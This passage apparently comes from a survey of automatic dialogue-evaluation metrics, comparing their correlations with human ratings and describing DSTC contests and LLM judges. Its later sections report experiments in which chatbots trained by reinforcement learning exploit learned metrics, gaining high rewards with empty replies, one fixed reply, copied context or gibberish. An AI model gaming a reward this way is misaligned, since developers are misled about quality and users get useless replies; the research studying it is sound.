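The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings, for single replies except in the last two rows. BERT-RUBER is RUBER with BERT in place of the recurrent network. METEOR, the word-overlap metric from 2005, is included for comparison. Gaps appear where a dataset has no reference replies.

| Rated data | RUBER | BERT-RUBER | MAUDE | USR | FED | METEOR |
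|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 0.259 | 0.348 | 0.083 | 0.423 | −0.135 | 0.391 |
| PersonaChat | 0.190 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.000 | 0.271 |
| ConvAI2 | −0.042 | 0.314 | 0.304 | 0.500 | −0.072 | 0.181 |
| DailyDialog | −0.094 | 0.128 | −0.073 | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | −0.039 | 0.148 | −0.057 | 0.255 | −0.044 | 0.055 |
| Twitter | 0.092 | 0.217 | 0.128 | 0.166 | −0.083 | 0.323 |
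| FED's replies | | | −0.094 | 0.117 | 0.095 | |
| FED's conversations | | | −0.280 | 0.062 | 0.320 | |
| DSTC9 conversations | | | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.120 | |

MAUDE shows the clearest advantage on data similar to its training data. It reaches 0.30 on PersonaChat and on ConvAI2, which is derived from PersonaChat, but no more than 0.13 on any other dataset in the table. On FED's conversations, it gave higher scores to the ones people liked less. USR transfers better, since its highest value is on ConvAI2 even though it was trained on Topical-Chat. But it is almost useless on DailyDialog and weak on Twitter.

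On the Twitter data, METEOR beats every learned metric in the table. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the simple chatbots that wrote the replies. The chatbots' worst replies consist of irrelevant words, so comparing them with the reference shows that they are bad. METEOR fails on the DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues replies, which came from better systems.

Most of the 23 metrics did best on the data from their own papers. HolisticEval, which averages several scores from language models, is an extreme case. It correlated at 0.764 with the coherence ratings its makers collected, but at between −0.12 and 0.20 with the ratings in the first six rows of the table. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the causes include the training text, as well as design choices and settings that suit one dataset.

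### Why agreement drops

Unfamiliar subjects are only part of the explanation, because correlations also vary between datasets whose contexts come from the same source. Three of the ten datasets use contexts from DailyDialog. On these, USR's correlations are 0.645, 0.640 and 0.057, and FED's are 0.507, 0.159 and 0.064. RUBER was trained on DailyDialog, but its correlation on the third dataset, the one in the table, was −0.094.

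The three datasets differ in where the replies came from. The first contains only replies from an older kind of recurrent network, and the second mixes such replies with human ones. The third uses replies from a newer network that generates them and a system that picks existing ones. If these two systems rarely produce nonsense, the remaining differences in quality are smaller and harder to detect.

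A narrow range of quality lowers the correlation even if the metric works as well as before. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, the correlation between score and quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + 1}}$$

This gives 0.89 for $\sigma_q = 2$, 0.71 for $\sigma_q = 1$ and 0.24 for $\sigma_q = 0.25$. The value falls as $\sigma_q$ shrinks, which is the pooling effect in reverse, and 0.24 is the relevant figure for a reward.

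Noise in the ratings explains little of the metrics' low correlation with human judgements on the third DailyDialog dataset. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.42 between raters, with eight to ten raters per reply. Under the noise model from the first section, a perfect metric would correlate at about 0.93 with the average of nine raters. The best of the 23 metrics, DEB, reached 0.363. It was trained on misleading replies that people wrote to look relevant, which are harder cases than random negatives.

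Human ratings can be much noisier in other datasets. For *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) hired crowd workers to rate chatbot conversations. The workers' agreement was near random unless they came from a pool already known to be reliable.

Raters also judge different qualities under the same name. Mendonça and colleagues point out that some guidelines define coherence as relevance to the previous sentence, others as keeping to a theme, and others as readability. USR's scores agreed well with the coherence ratings of DailyDialog replies but poorly with those of FED's conversations. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the two groups of raters understood the word differently.

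### Length, source and level

When Yeh and colleagues grouped the replies by context length, most metrics agreed less with human ratings as the context grew. A few stayed about the same, and FED, HolisticEval and a third metric built on GPT-2 improved. They attribute the differences to the underlying language models, since BERT can process only a limited length of text and learns mainly how neighbouring sentences fit together. But the effect of length is hard to isolate, because contexts average 23 words in ConvAI2 and 232 in DSTC9. Comparing short and long contexts therefore largely means comparing different datasets, with different chatbots and rating questions.

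The source of a reply affects some metrics more than others. USR's correlation was 0.415 on retrieved replies and 0.149 on generated ones. Learning from random negatives can explain only part of this gap. It trains a metric to detect replies that don't fit the context, which is the typical fault of retrieved replies because they are usually human sentences. But MAUDE also learned from random negatives, and its correlation was lower on retrieved replies (0.031) than on generated ones (0.161).

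A metric that agrees poorly with ratings of single conversations can agree well once scores are averaged for each chatbot. FlowScore, which tracks how information develops over a conversation, had a correlation of 0.140 with ratings of single DSTC9 conversations and 0.900 with the chatbots' average ratings. A developer could use it to rank chatbots, but as a reward for single conversations it would be mostly noise.

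Some of the high system-level figures are fragile. On the Twitter data, BERT-RUBER's system-level correlation is 0.825 by Pearson and 0.093 by Spearman. A few outlying systems can produce this pattern. (Yeh and colleagues count 11 systems for Twitter and 20 for DSTC9, but the significance marks in their tables fit only if the numbers are the other way round.)

### Averaging several metrics

Yeh and colleagues also averaged the scores of all the metrics. Across the six datasets with reference replies, this average had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.39 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for DEB, the best single metric overall. On four of the six, at least one metric still beat the average, but nobody knows in advance which metric will be best for a given dataset.

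Averaging helps because different metrics make different mistakes. Suppose $k$ metrics on the same scale each correlate at $\rho$ with the ratings and at $\tau$ with each other. Their average then correlates with the ratings at

$$\rho \sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\tau}}$$

If four metrics each have a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ with human judgements, their average reaches 0.44 when the metrics' correlation with each other, $\tau$, is 0.3, but only 0.31 when $\tau$ is 0.9. RUBER's successors tend towards the second case. BERT-RUBER and two later metrics use RUBER's kind of loss and are trained on DailyDialog, and their scores closely resemble each other.

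Some of the 23 metrics need a reference reply, so the full average could not serve as a reward in live conversations. A combination of USR, DEB and two others that need no reference did almost as well, with a mean of 0.38.

### Hidden test sets

Developers can adjust a metric to any rated data they can see, so the Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of research contests, keeps its test ratings hidden. In the 2021 round, DSTC10, nine teams could test their metrics on 14 public datasets before the organisers (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues) applied them to five hidden ones. The rules forbade training directly on human quality scores.

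The organisers' baseline, which combines the similarity between reply and context with a language model's probabilities, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.184 with the hidden ratings. The winning team reached 0.296. All nine teams did worse on the hidden data than on the public data. One team's correlation fell from 0.522, by far the best public result, to 0.023.

The drop more likely came from teams partly fitting their metrics to the public ratings than from differences between the datasets, which is the organisers' explanation. The organisers' own baseline rose from 0.137 on the public data to 0.184 on the hidden data, so the hidden data were not harder in general. The winning metric did much better where reply quality varied widely. It reached 0.375 on PersonaChat replies from eight chatbots, a human and a random draw, but 0.117 on a dataset with only human replies.

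Two years later, the leading entry in DSTC11 used ChatGPT. Mendonça and colleagues prompted it to rate a reply from 1 to 5 on a named quality and return only the number. It occasionally continued the conversation instead, and they had to prompt it again. They combined its ratings with those of older metrics, including one trained on random negatives and one trained on damaged replies.

On single English replies, this entry's average correlation over four qualities was 0.482, against 0.294 for the baseline. On whole English conversations, it was 0.534 against 0.241. The overall dialogue-level figure, 0.685, is less reliable because a third of it comes from three Spanish conversations, on which the entry and the baseline both scored 0.808.

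A second task used English text that a program had reworded without changing its meaning. The ChatGPT entry again came first on single replies, scoring 0.489, but on whole conversations it scored 0.303, below the baseline's 0.480. The gap is uncertain because there were only 59 conversations, but it is a reason not to trust the first result too much.

### Ten qualities in DSTC12

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which tested metrics on ten qualities separately. Students talked to one of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and then rated the conversation. The hidden test set had 120 of these conversations. Teams could only use open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best automatic judges of the time would have done. The baseline prompted Llama-3-8B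 for all the ratings. The table shows Spearman correlations.

| Quality | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.065 | −0.079 | −0.118 |
| Trust | −0.112 | 0.007 | 0.241 |
| Skill | −0.096 | −0.225 | −0.109 |
| Talent | 0.096 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| Capability | 0.068 | 0.128 | 0.172 |
| Relevance | 0.234 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Avoiding repetition | 0.385 | 0.107 | 0.222 |
| Proactivity | −0.025 | −0.146 | 0.019 |
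| Curiosity | 0.225 | 0.369 | 0.006 |
| Overall | 0.377 | 0.310 | 0.312 |
| Mean, ignoring signs | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
| Mean, keeping signs | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

The official ranking ignores the signs of the correlations, in case a team had reversed a scale. As a result, a metric can get credit for scores that run opposite to the human judgements, as Team 1 does for its correlation of −0.225 on skill. If the signs count, Team 1 falls behind Team 2. With 120 conversations, even random scores would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.07.

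Part of the failure comes from differences in wording between the students' questions and the baseline's prompt. For proactivity, the students judged whether the chatbot moved the conversation along different topics, but the prompt was about whether the chatbot anticipated the user's needs. For empathy, the students were asked whether their partner had "genuine empathy". Someone who thinks a machine can't have any will say no, whatever the transcript shows. The prompt covered only whether the chatbot showed understanding and compassion. The students' question about the overall conversation left less room for such a mismatch, and all three metrics did reasonably well on it.

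The organisers also noticed that all the metrics favoured the chatbot from Mistral, which the students ranked much lower. A chatbot trained on one of these metrics might imitate Mistral's style and so please its users less.

### Human preferences inside the judge

A prompted judge needs no ratings of the conversations it scores, but ChatGPT learned from replies that people had ranked, including replies in dialogues, so it isn't strictly a label-free metric. Most chatbots now used as judges have had some training of this kind.

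FED's DialoGPT learned only to predict Reddit conversations, so if FED agrees with human raters, unlabelled text was enough. ChatGPT may agree with them because it learned from earlier raters what people like. Researchers also often add human input when they set up the judge. Mendonça and colleagues, for example, chose the prompt, out of several, that worked best on held-out data, and used ratings to decide how much each score should count.

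This hardly matters to someone who only wants to measure a chatbot, but a judge's success is no evidence that a reward can be learned without human judgements.

### Have prompted judges replaced the older metrics?

In 2023 the older metrics were still useful alongside language-model judges. *xDial-Eval* (2023) compared both kinds on 14,930 rated replies and 8,691 conversations in ten languages, and a combination of the two agreed with people better than ChatGPT alone did. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) tested 30 language models on 12 rated datasets and checked whether they could detect deliberately damaged replies.

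*MEDAL* (2025) notes that most of the rated datasets are older than today's language models and draw on the same few dialogue collections. A metric that does well on them may do less well on conversations with current chatbots, which make different mistakes.

Unlike RUBER and its successors, judges need no training on the dialogue collection, and a developer can have them rate a new quality by describing it. Their best agreement figures from 2026 are also far higher than any of Yeh and colleagues' turn-level results. In *MultiTalk* (2026), which tests speech models in conversations with several people, the judge Gemma-4-31B had a Spearman correlation of 0.898 with human final scores on 100 samples. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations for both ratings and rankings. In *SocialPersona* (2026), GPT-5.5's ratings correlated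 with the average of three raters on every quality at the 0.01 significance level, which requires a correlation of at least about 0.46 for 30 replies.

The 0.898 in *MultiTalk* is good evidence for using judges to compare systems, but weaker evidence that they can tell similar replies apart. The 100 samples come from five models, so differences between the models can account for part of that figure.

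Judges do worse on subtler qualities. In *StoryMI* (2026), a paper on simulated therapy sessions, their scores had a correlation of 0.33 with human ratings of how deeply a conversation explored its subject and 0.36 with ratings of whether it progressed. For coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method, the correlations were within 0.10 of zero. Noisy ratings can't explain the result for adherence, because the human raters agreed well on it (a kappa of 0.79).

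A strong model and a careful prompt do not guarantee high agreement either. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 50 DailyDialog samples after extensive work on the prompt. The model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, but above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o's scores for ethical guidance correlated with the average human rating at 0.339.

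Low agreement between a metric and human scores is weak evidence against the metric when the human raters disagree with each other. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) covers practice exams in which medical students question a simulated patient. Human agreement on naturalness, fluency and coherence was close to zero, so the judge had no consistent human scores to match. With a checklist, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with human scores was 0.82 on the exam stations that involved only a patient, but 0.33 over all stations.

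However, disagreement among raters is often not the main reason a judge's scores differ from theirs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply. Where only two of the five chose the most common score, a judge's agreement with that score was 0.34. Where three or four chose it, agreement among the people was much higher, but the judge's agreement rose only to 0.38. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 replies, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967, so noise in their ratings can explain almost none of a judge's disagreement with them.

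### Judges share their mistakes

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* found no sign that GPT-4o favoured its own writing when used as a judge, which is a common worry with such judges. Gemini 2.5 ranked the systems in much the same order as GPT-4o.

A bias that several judges share is harder to find, because comparing them with each other won't reveal it. The *MultiTalk* figures contain a hint of one. On general quality, Gemma correlated with people at 0.845, a second judge, Qwen3.5-27B, correlated with people at 0.761, and the two judges correlated with each other at 0.838. If they had nothing in common except what they share with the human ratings, the last figure would be about $0.845 \times 0.761 \approx 0.64$. The correlation that remains between the judges once the human ratings are taken out is

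$$\frac{0.838 - 0.643}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.845^2)(1 - 0.761^2)}} \approx 0.56$$

On the other two groups of criteria it is 0.33 and 0.22. Some of this may come from noise in the human ratings, since two good judges could agree on a reply that the raters misjudged. But the preference for Mistral in DSTC12 shows that automatic scorers can also have a common bias that users don't share.

Averaging a panel of judges reduces error less when the judges share errors. Under the averaging formula above, nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.44 reduce the error only as much as two independent judges would, which matches the numbers in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

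## Training chatbots to maximise learned metrics

A group at Zurich University of Applied Sciences twice trained chatbots to maximise learned metrics. In 2019 they used one metric trained on human ratings, and in 2022 they used six, mostly trained on unlabelled text. Both times, the reward rose while the chatbots increasingly gave empty, copied or endlessly repeated replies.

### AutoJudge and the empty conversation

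Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, built a metric called AutoJudge from conversations that chatbots had with themselves. Two copies of each of five chatbots continued each of 100 Twitter contexts for ten turns. Three crowd workers rated each of the 5,000 replies from 1 to 5, at $0.15 a rating, or $2,250 in total. A program then assigned each reply one final label, giving some workers' ratings more weight than others'.

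AutoJudge is ADEM without the half that compares the reply with a reference:

$$\text{score}(c, r) = \frac{\mathbf{c}^{T} M \mathbf{r} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

As in ADEM, the ratings determine only the matrix part, here $M$.

On conversations left out of training, AutoJudge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.573 with the human labels. This is better than it looks, because the judges often disagreed (the median Spearman correlation between two of them was 0.403), which limits how closely any metric can match their labels. Under the noise model from the first section, a perfect metric would reach about 0.63 if the final labels were as noisy as single ratings, and about 0.82 if they were as reliable as an average of three. Deriu and Cieliebak also tested AutoJudge on chatbots it had not seen in training, where ADEM had failed, and the average correlation was still 0.544.

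Some of this agreement may arise because the conversations get worse as they go on. In two of the paper's three sample conversations, the human ratings start at 5 and end at 1, and AutoJudge's scores also fall. A scorer that simply gave later turns lower scores would also correlate with such ratings.

Deriu and Cieliebak first used AutoJudge to choose among the five chatbots' replies at each turn, which is best-of-$n$ selection with $n = 5$. Judges gave the resulting conversations an average of 3.47, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot and 2.02 for the worst. The 0.16 lead over the best chatbot could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.14 if ratings of conversations have a standard deviation of 1. But the five chatbots averaged 2.74, so selecting replies with AutoJudge was clearly better than selecting them at random.

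The researchers used reinforcement learning to train HRED, one of the five chatbots, to raise the sum of AutoJudge's scores over a conversation. The sum rose from 21.74 to 37.41 within 80 episodes, but many of the conversations became incoherent or useless. According to the paper's appendix, every reply was empty when the reward peaked, because the chatbot ended each message before writing a word. If these conversations had ten turns, like the rated ones, the empty replies scored an average of 3.7 per turn, compared with averages between 2.9 and 3.4 for the three sample conversations.

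Deriu and Cieliebak blame a lack of coverage in the rated replies, which came from five fully trained chatbots. None of the replies were empty, and no chatbot gave the same answer to everything, so AutoJudge never learned that these behaviours are bad. This matters because, for a given context, the score is linear in $\mathbf{r}$ and keeps rising as the reply's vector moves in the direction $M^{T}\mathbf{c}$. The ratings can show which direction is better among ordinary replies, but the same slope applies to vectors far from any rated reply. There was also little data to fit the slope. If the vectors have 1,000 entries each, as the network sizes in the paper suggest, $M$ has a million entries to fit to 5,000 ratings.

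When the researchers added artificial bad replies to the training data, AutoJudge's correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.50 and the RL results did not improve. Changing the number of conversations per update or the RL algorithm didn't help either. Learning from human ratings therefore did not protect against replies unlike any that people had rated.

### Letting RL find the bad examples

Adding bad replies by hand only works if the developer can guess which ones RL will find. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, let RL find them instead. Their metric, ATT (Adversarial Turing Test), is a classifier that learns to tell human replies from machine-written ones on Reddit, without ratings. Its training alternates between two phases:

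1. *Attack.* A chatbot learns by RL to write replies that the classifier takes for human. The phase ends when the classifier's accuracy has fallen far enough or after a fixed number of steps.
2. *Defence.* The classifier trains on these replies and on those from all earlier attacks until it recognises them, or until it reaches its own step limit.

The set-up resembles the adversarial training that Li and colleagues used in 2017, but here the chatbot is trained only to improve the classifier. Each attack therefore starts again from the original chatbot. Because the classifier also keeps training on old attacks, it doesn't forget them. In the fifth round, an attacker fooled the classifier by answering "Why does anything exist?" with mock-biblical gibberish. After about 30 rounds, its accuracy stayed above 0.75 against every attack so far.

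In early versions, attackers tended to find one pattern that fooled the classifier in almost any context. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues added a second classifier, trained to tell real replies from random ones, and used the geometric mean of the two scores. A reply that ignores its context should then score low.

The table compares the finished ATT with a classifier trained only once, on replies from DialoGPT. It shows how often each correctly told human replies from machine ones. Chance is 0.5.

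| Source of the machine replies | Trained once | ATT |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, words drawn at random | 0.458 | 0.695 |
| GPT-3, most probable words | 0.699 | 0.857 |
| GPT-3, words drawn at random | 0.460 | 0.626 |
| Most successful RL attacker | 0.518 | 0.853 |
| A message copied from the context | 0.977 | 0.967 |

ATT was not trained on GPT-3's replies, so the improvement on them suggests that it generalises beyond its training data. But all these replies answer Reddit messages, and the RL attackers all started from the same chatbot.

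### BlenderBot against six scores

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, used ATT and five other scores as rewards for training the chatbot BlenderBot. The others were MAUDE, three versions of USR (its retrieval score, its masked-word score and the full combination) and the likelihood of the reply under BlenderBot's own language model. They ran the experiment on DailyDialog, EmpatheticDialogues and PersonaChat, retraining USR for each dataset and using the published versions of the other metrics.

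Their algorithm, *advantage actor-critic*, trains a second network, the critic, alongside the chatbot. For each context $c$ from the collection:

1. BlenderBot generates a reply $r$.
2. The metric scores it, which gives the reward $R(c, r)$.
3. The critic, whose prediction is $Q(c, r)$, learns to predict rewards more accurately.
4. The program computes the reply's *advantage*, $A(c, r) = R(c, r) - Q(c, r) + Q(c', r')$, where the last term is the critic's prediction for the next step.
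5. BlenderBot's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction $A(c, r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r \mid c)$.

For simplicity, this example leaves out the next step. If the critic predicts 0.6 and the metric gives the reply 0.9, the advantage is 0.3 and the update makes the reply more probable. If the metric gives it 0.4 instead, the advantage is −0.2 and the reply becomes less probable.

Each run had 15 epochs of 500 updates. The researchers did ten runs for each of the 18 combinations of score and collection, and analysed the one that reached the highest reward on test contexts. Choosing the best of ten runs is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it shows what RL can find, which may differ from what it usually finds. However, a developer with no other measure of quality would also keep the run with the highest reward.

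### Copies, fixed replies and templates

Deriu and colleagues found that in 13 of the 18 combinations, BlenderBot ended up giving the same reply whatever the context. With MAUDE as the reward on DailyDialog, the reply was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" In one example, MAUDE scored this reply 0.990 after an exchange about whether a manager had given an answer yet. With ATT on PersonaChat, the reply was a string of exclamation marks, digits, asterisks and swear words, even though ATT's second classifier was meant to rule out such all-purpose replies.

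In three combinations, the chatbot copied the context, sometimes with small changes such as "I" for "you". For example, a patient describes a sudden pain, the doctor asks about recent exercise, and BlenderBot repeats both messages. USR's retrieval score for this reply is 0.999.

In the remaining two, both of which used the full USR, the chatbot copied words from the context into a template. On DailyDialog, the template began "i'm not sure if i'd like to", continued with a copied phrase and ended with a promise to let the other person know.

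"Fixed reply" is a loose description in some cases. With the language-model score on PersonaChat, the most common reply made up only about 1% of all replies. The researchers used a program to classify the results by how often replies recurred and how much they overlapped with the context. The program could not classify five of the 18 combinations, so the researchers classified those by hand.

Some of the fixed replies are also fine on their own. The chatbot trained to maximise the language-model score on EmpatheticDialogues always replied, "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?", which is a decent answer to anyone who opens with bad news. A metric that scores a single reply in a single context cannot detect that the chatbot gives everybody the same reply.

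### Higher scores than human replies

The table compares the average scores of human replies with those of the strategy (a fixed reply, copying or a template) that the researchers extracted from the best run. The full USR score is on a different scale from the others.

| Score used as reward | DailyDialog, human | DailyDialog, RL | Empathetic-Dialogues, human | Empathetic-Dialogues, RL | PersonaChat, human | PersonaChat, RL |
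|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.994 | 0.927 | 0.977 |
| USR, masked words | 0.409 | 0.505 | 0.384 | 0.912 | 0.267 | 0.852 |
| USR, full | 7.904 | 7.091 | 7.611 | 7.240 | 7.512 | 7.542 |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.435 | 0.120 | 0.731 | 0.0024 | 0.813 |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.985 | 0.942 | 0.976 | 0.951 | 0.933 |
| Language model | 0.183 | 0.239 | 0.264 | 0.333 | 0.153 | 0.250 |

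In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the replies found by RL scored higher than the human ones. The exceptions are the full USR on DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues, and MAUDE on PersonaChat. The last two may be artefacts, because the researchers scored a simplified version of what the chatbot did. The actual trained chatbots averaged 8.67 under the full USR on EmpatheticDialogues and 0.98 under MAUDE on PersonaChat, both above the human scores. The chatbot stayed below the human replies only under the full USR on DailyDialog, where it averaged 7.65.

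Even there, Deriu and colleagues got high scores from the full USR by simply repeating the context as the reply: 9.429 on DailyDialog, 9.617 on EmpatheticDialogues and 8.933 on PersonaChat. These scores are higher than any that RL achieved with the full USR, so RL's failure to exploit a metric does not show that the metric is safe. Copying also scored above human replies under the masked-word and language-model metrics on all three collections. ATT was the only metric that never scored copying above human replies, in line with its results on Reddit.

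The human scores for DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues may be wrong. They are identical to a retrieval chatbot's scores on five of the six metrics, although crowd workers rated the chatbot and the humans differently, so one of the rows is probably a copying mistake. Even if the human row is really the chatbot's, the comparison is still with good replies, because the workers rated this chatbot about as highly as people. The two rows differ on PersonaChat.

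### How well the same metrics agreed with people

Deriu and colleagues also checked the six scores against human ratings in the usual way. For each collection, they took 100 contexts with replies from several chatbots and one person, which gave 600 to 800 replies. Three crowd workers rated each reply from 0 to 2. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each score and the average rating.

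| Score | DailyDialog | EmpatheticDialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| USR, masked words | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| USR, full | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| ATT | 0.15 | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| MAUDE | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Language model | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

USR's retrieval score is the clearest case of a metric that correlates with human judgements but is still easy to exploit. Its correlations are above 0.5 on every collection, yet on DailyDialog it gives a nearly perfect score to a reply that just copies the context. A good explanation is that the metric was trained to distinguish real replies from randomly chosen ones, and a copy of the context closely resembles a reply that belongs there. Part of the correlation comes from pooling replies from different sources, including a chatbot that the researchers deliberately undertrained. That chatbot's replies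 on DailyDialog averaged 0.73, against 1.78 for the human replies.

ATT's failure is weaker evidence about metrics that agree with people, because ATT hardly agreed with them on two of the three collections. It scored even human replies on DailyDialog and PersonaChat close to zero, probably because these tidy conversations are so different from those on Reddit. The result does show that ATT's defence, which withstood 30 rounds of attacks on Reddit data, did not transfer to a different attacker and different conversations.

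Nobody asked people to rate the replies that the chatbots learned through RL. This hardly matters for swear words and copied messages, but it would be useful to know how much worse people find the milder fixed replies than a normal reply.

### What the RL algorithm contributed

Poor exploration may also contribute to the collapse into a single reply. In one run, the share of contexts that received the same reply rose from 0 to 0.94, while the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92. BlenderBot's language-model loss, which is low when the model gives its next word a high probability, fell from about 4 to 0.5. Deriu and colleagues suspect that once the chatbot gives one reply nearly all the probability, it rarely produces others, so training can't find better ones.

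The algorithm as described also has no KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving away from the starting model's output probabilities. Such a penalty would probably have stopped ATT's strings of swear words, which BlenderBot would hardly ever produce by itself. It would do less to prevent a bland question about hobbies.

Both points concern how the chatbot reached the bad replies. Those replies scored higher than human ones solely because of a fault in the metric, and the result for copying did not depend on RL.

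### Small edits that ADEM gets wrong

Sai and colleagues showed in 2019 that simple edits to a reply can make a metric score it wrongly. They searched for the replies that ADEM overrated most. They also took Twitter conversations that three people had rated at least 4 on average, edited the replies using hand-written rules, and recorded how often ADEM scored the edited version higher.

| Change to the reply | Average score | New version scores higher |
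|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Only nouns kept | 2.73 | 51% |
| Replaced by "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

ADEM gives sentences the same average score forwards and backwards. It also scores one cheerful greeting above the real reply in 87% of conversations, even though it can compare each reply with the reference. Replies that repeat the context average 3.03, which is also higher than the real replies. Removing punctuation should have barely changed the scores, since people still gave the edited replies 4.83 on average, but the correlation between ADEM's scores before and after the edit was only 0.55.

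Nearly all the scores lie close to 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Lowe and colleagues, who built ADEM, had noticed this clustering and attributed it to the squared-error loss, which heavily penalises extreme scores that are wrong. Sai and colleagues blame the multiplication of vectors in the formula, which they say pushes the replies' vectors close together. The greeting's lead of 0.43 is more than one standard deviation, though it looks small on a five-point scale.

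Like AutoJudge's score, ADEM's is linear in the reply's vector, so Sai and colleagues could follow the gradient to vectors that scored between 4.6 and 4.9. They then searched 470,000 tweets for messages with similar vectors, and the best they found averaged 3.62. Scoring every tweet raised this average to 3.93. Real messages apparently don't have the vectors that score highest. A chatbot can write far more messages than a list of tweets contains, so it might get closer.

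### Attempts at repair and later tests

Zhao and colleagues responded directly to these results. They trained a RoBERTa-based metric on human ratings of appropriateness, without reference responses, and found no "magic responses" that always scored high. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence without a determined search, which RL could provide. Their metric's scores also barely correlated with grammatical correctness (Pearson correlation of 0.09), so the metric might do little to keep a chatbot grammatical.

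Another possible repair is to train the metric on harder negatives. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) tested metrics on its DailyDialog++ dataset, using five relevant and five misleading replies per context. Metrics that easily recognised random replies as irrelevant rated most of the misleading ones as relevant. Training on such examples should close this gap, but people wrote them to look relevant, and a chatbot trained with RL can make other kinds of mistake.

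*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) calls robustness an under-researched area and says that a metric should give paraphrases of a good reply about the same score as the original. Penalising every unusual reply would not meet this requirement, because a good paraphrase can be unusual too.

Language models prompted to judge dialogue can also miss the faults that RL exploits. For *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, researchers damaged replies and conversations in 14 ways and counted how often a judge lowered its score by more than a set amount. The table shows some results for three of the seven judges.

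| Damage | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply | 0.623 | 0.391 | 0.429 |
| Dull reply (rated for interest) | 0.433 | 0.107 | 0.245 |
| Repetition within a reply | 0.127 | 0.139 | 0.016 |
| Messages duplicated in a conversation | 0.230 | 0.095 | 0.665 |
| Repeating the other speaker | 0.285 | 0.090 | 0.445 |

ChatGPT had the best average correlation of the three judges, on both replies and conversations, but it was the worst at detecting when one speaker repeats the other. The detection rates somewhat understate how good the judges are, because a small drop in the score counts as a miss even though a model could still learn from it in RL. All the judges date from 2023, and current models may do much better.

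In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) turned several of these weaknesses into a benchmark of attacks on metrics. The attacks use fixed replies, ungrammatical replies, repeated context and added speaker tags, which are similar to the speaker markers that had inflated BLEU's correlation on Twitter. They tested trained metrics and prompted language models, and found that metrics that agree more closely with human ratings are not always more resistant to attack. Two metrics with similar correlations can therefore differ in how safe they are as rewards.

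The weakness also appears outside dialogue. In *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) built systems to exploit four metrics that score corrected sentences, one of them based on language models. Their systems scored higher on these metrics than the best genuine correction systems.

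## Learning a reward from how users respond

Users often show in their next message what they thought of a chatbot's reply. "Haha, exactly" suggests the user liked the reply, and "No, I asked for Python" suggests they didn't. FED used invented follow-ups like these, but stored conversations contain real ones. A program that recognises approval or annoyance in them can turn old conversations into training data for a reward, without asking anybody for ratings.

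### Seven signals from live conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried this in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), using conversations from their own website, where people had talked to more than 40 chatbots. They computed seven signals from 14,232 pairs of a user message and a chatbot reply. The reward is a sum of these signals with similar weights, from 0.12 to 0.16.

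- *Sentiment.* A network called DeepMoji reads the user's response and estimates how likely each of 64 common emoji would be to accompany it. The researchers gave happier emoji higher weights, and the signal is the weighted sum.
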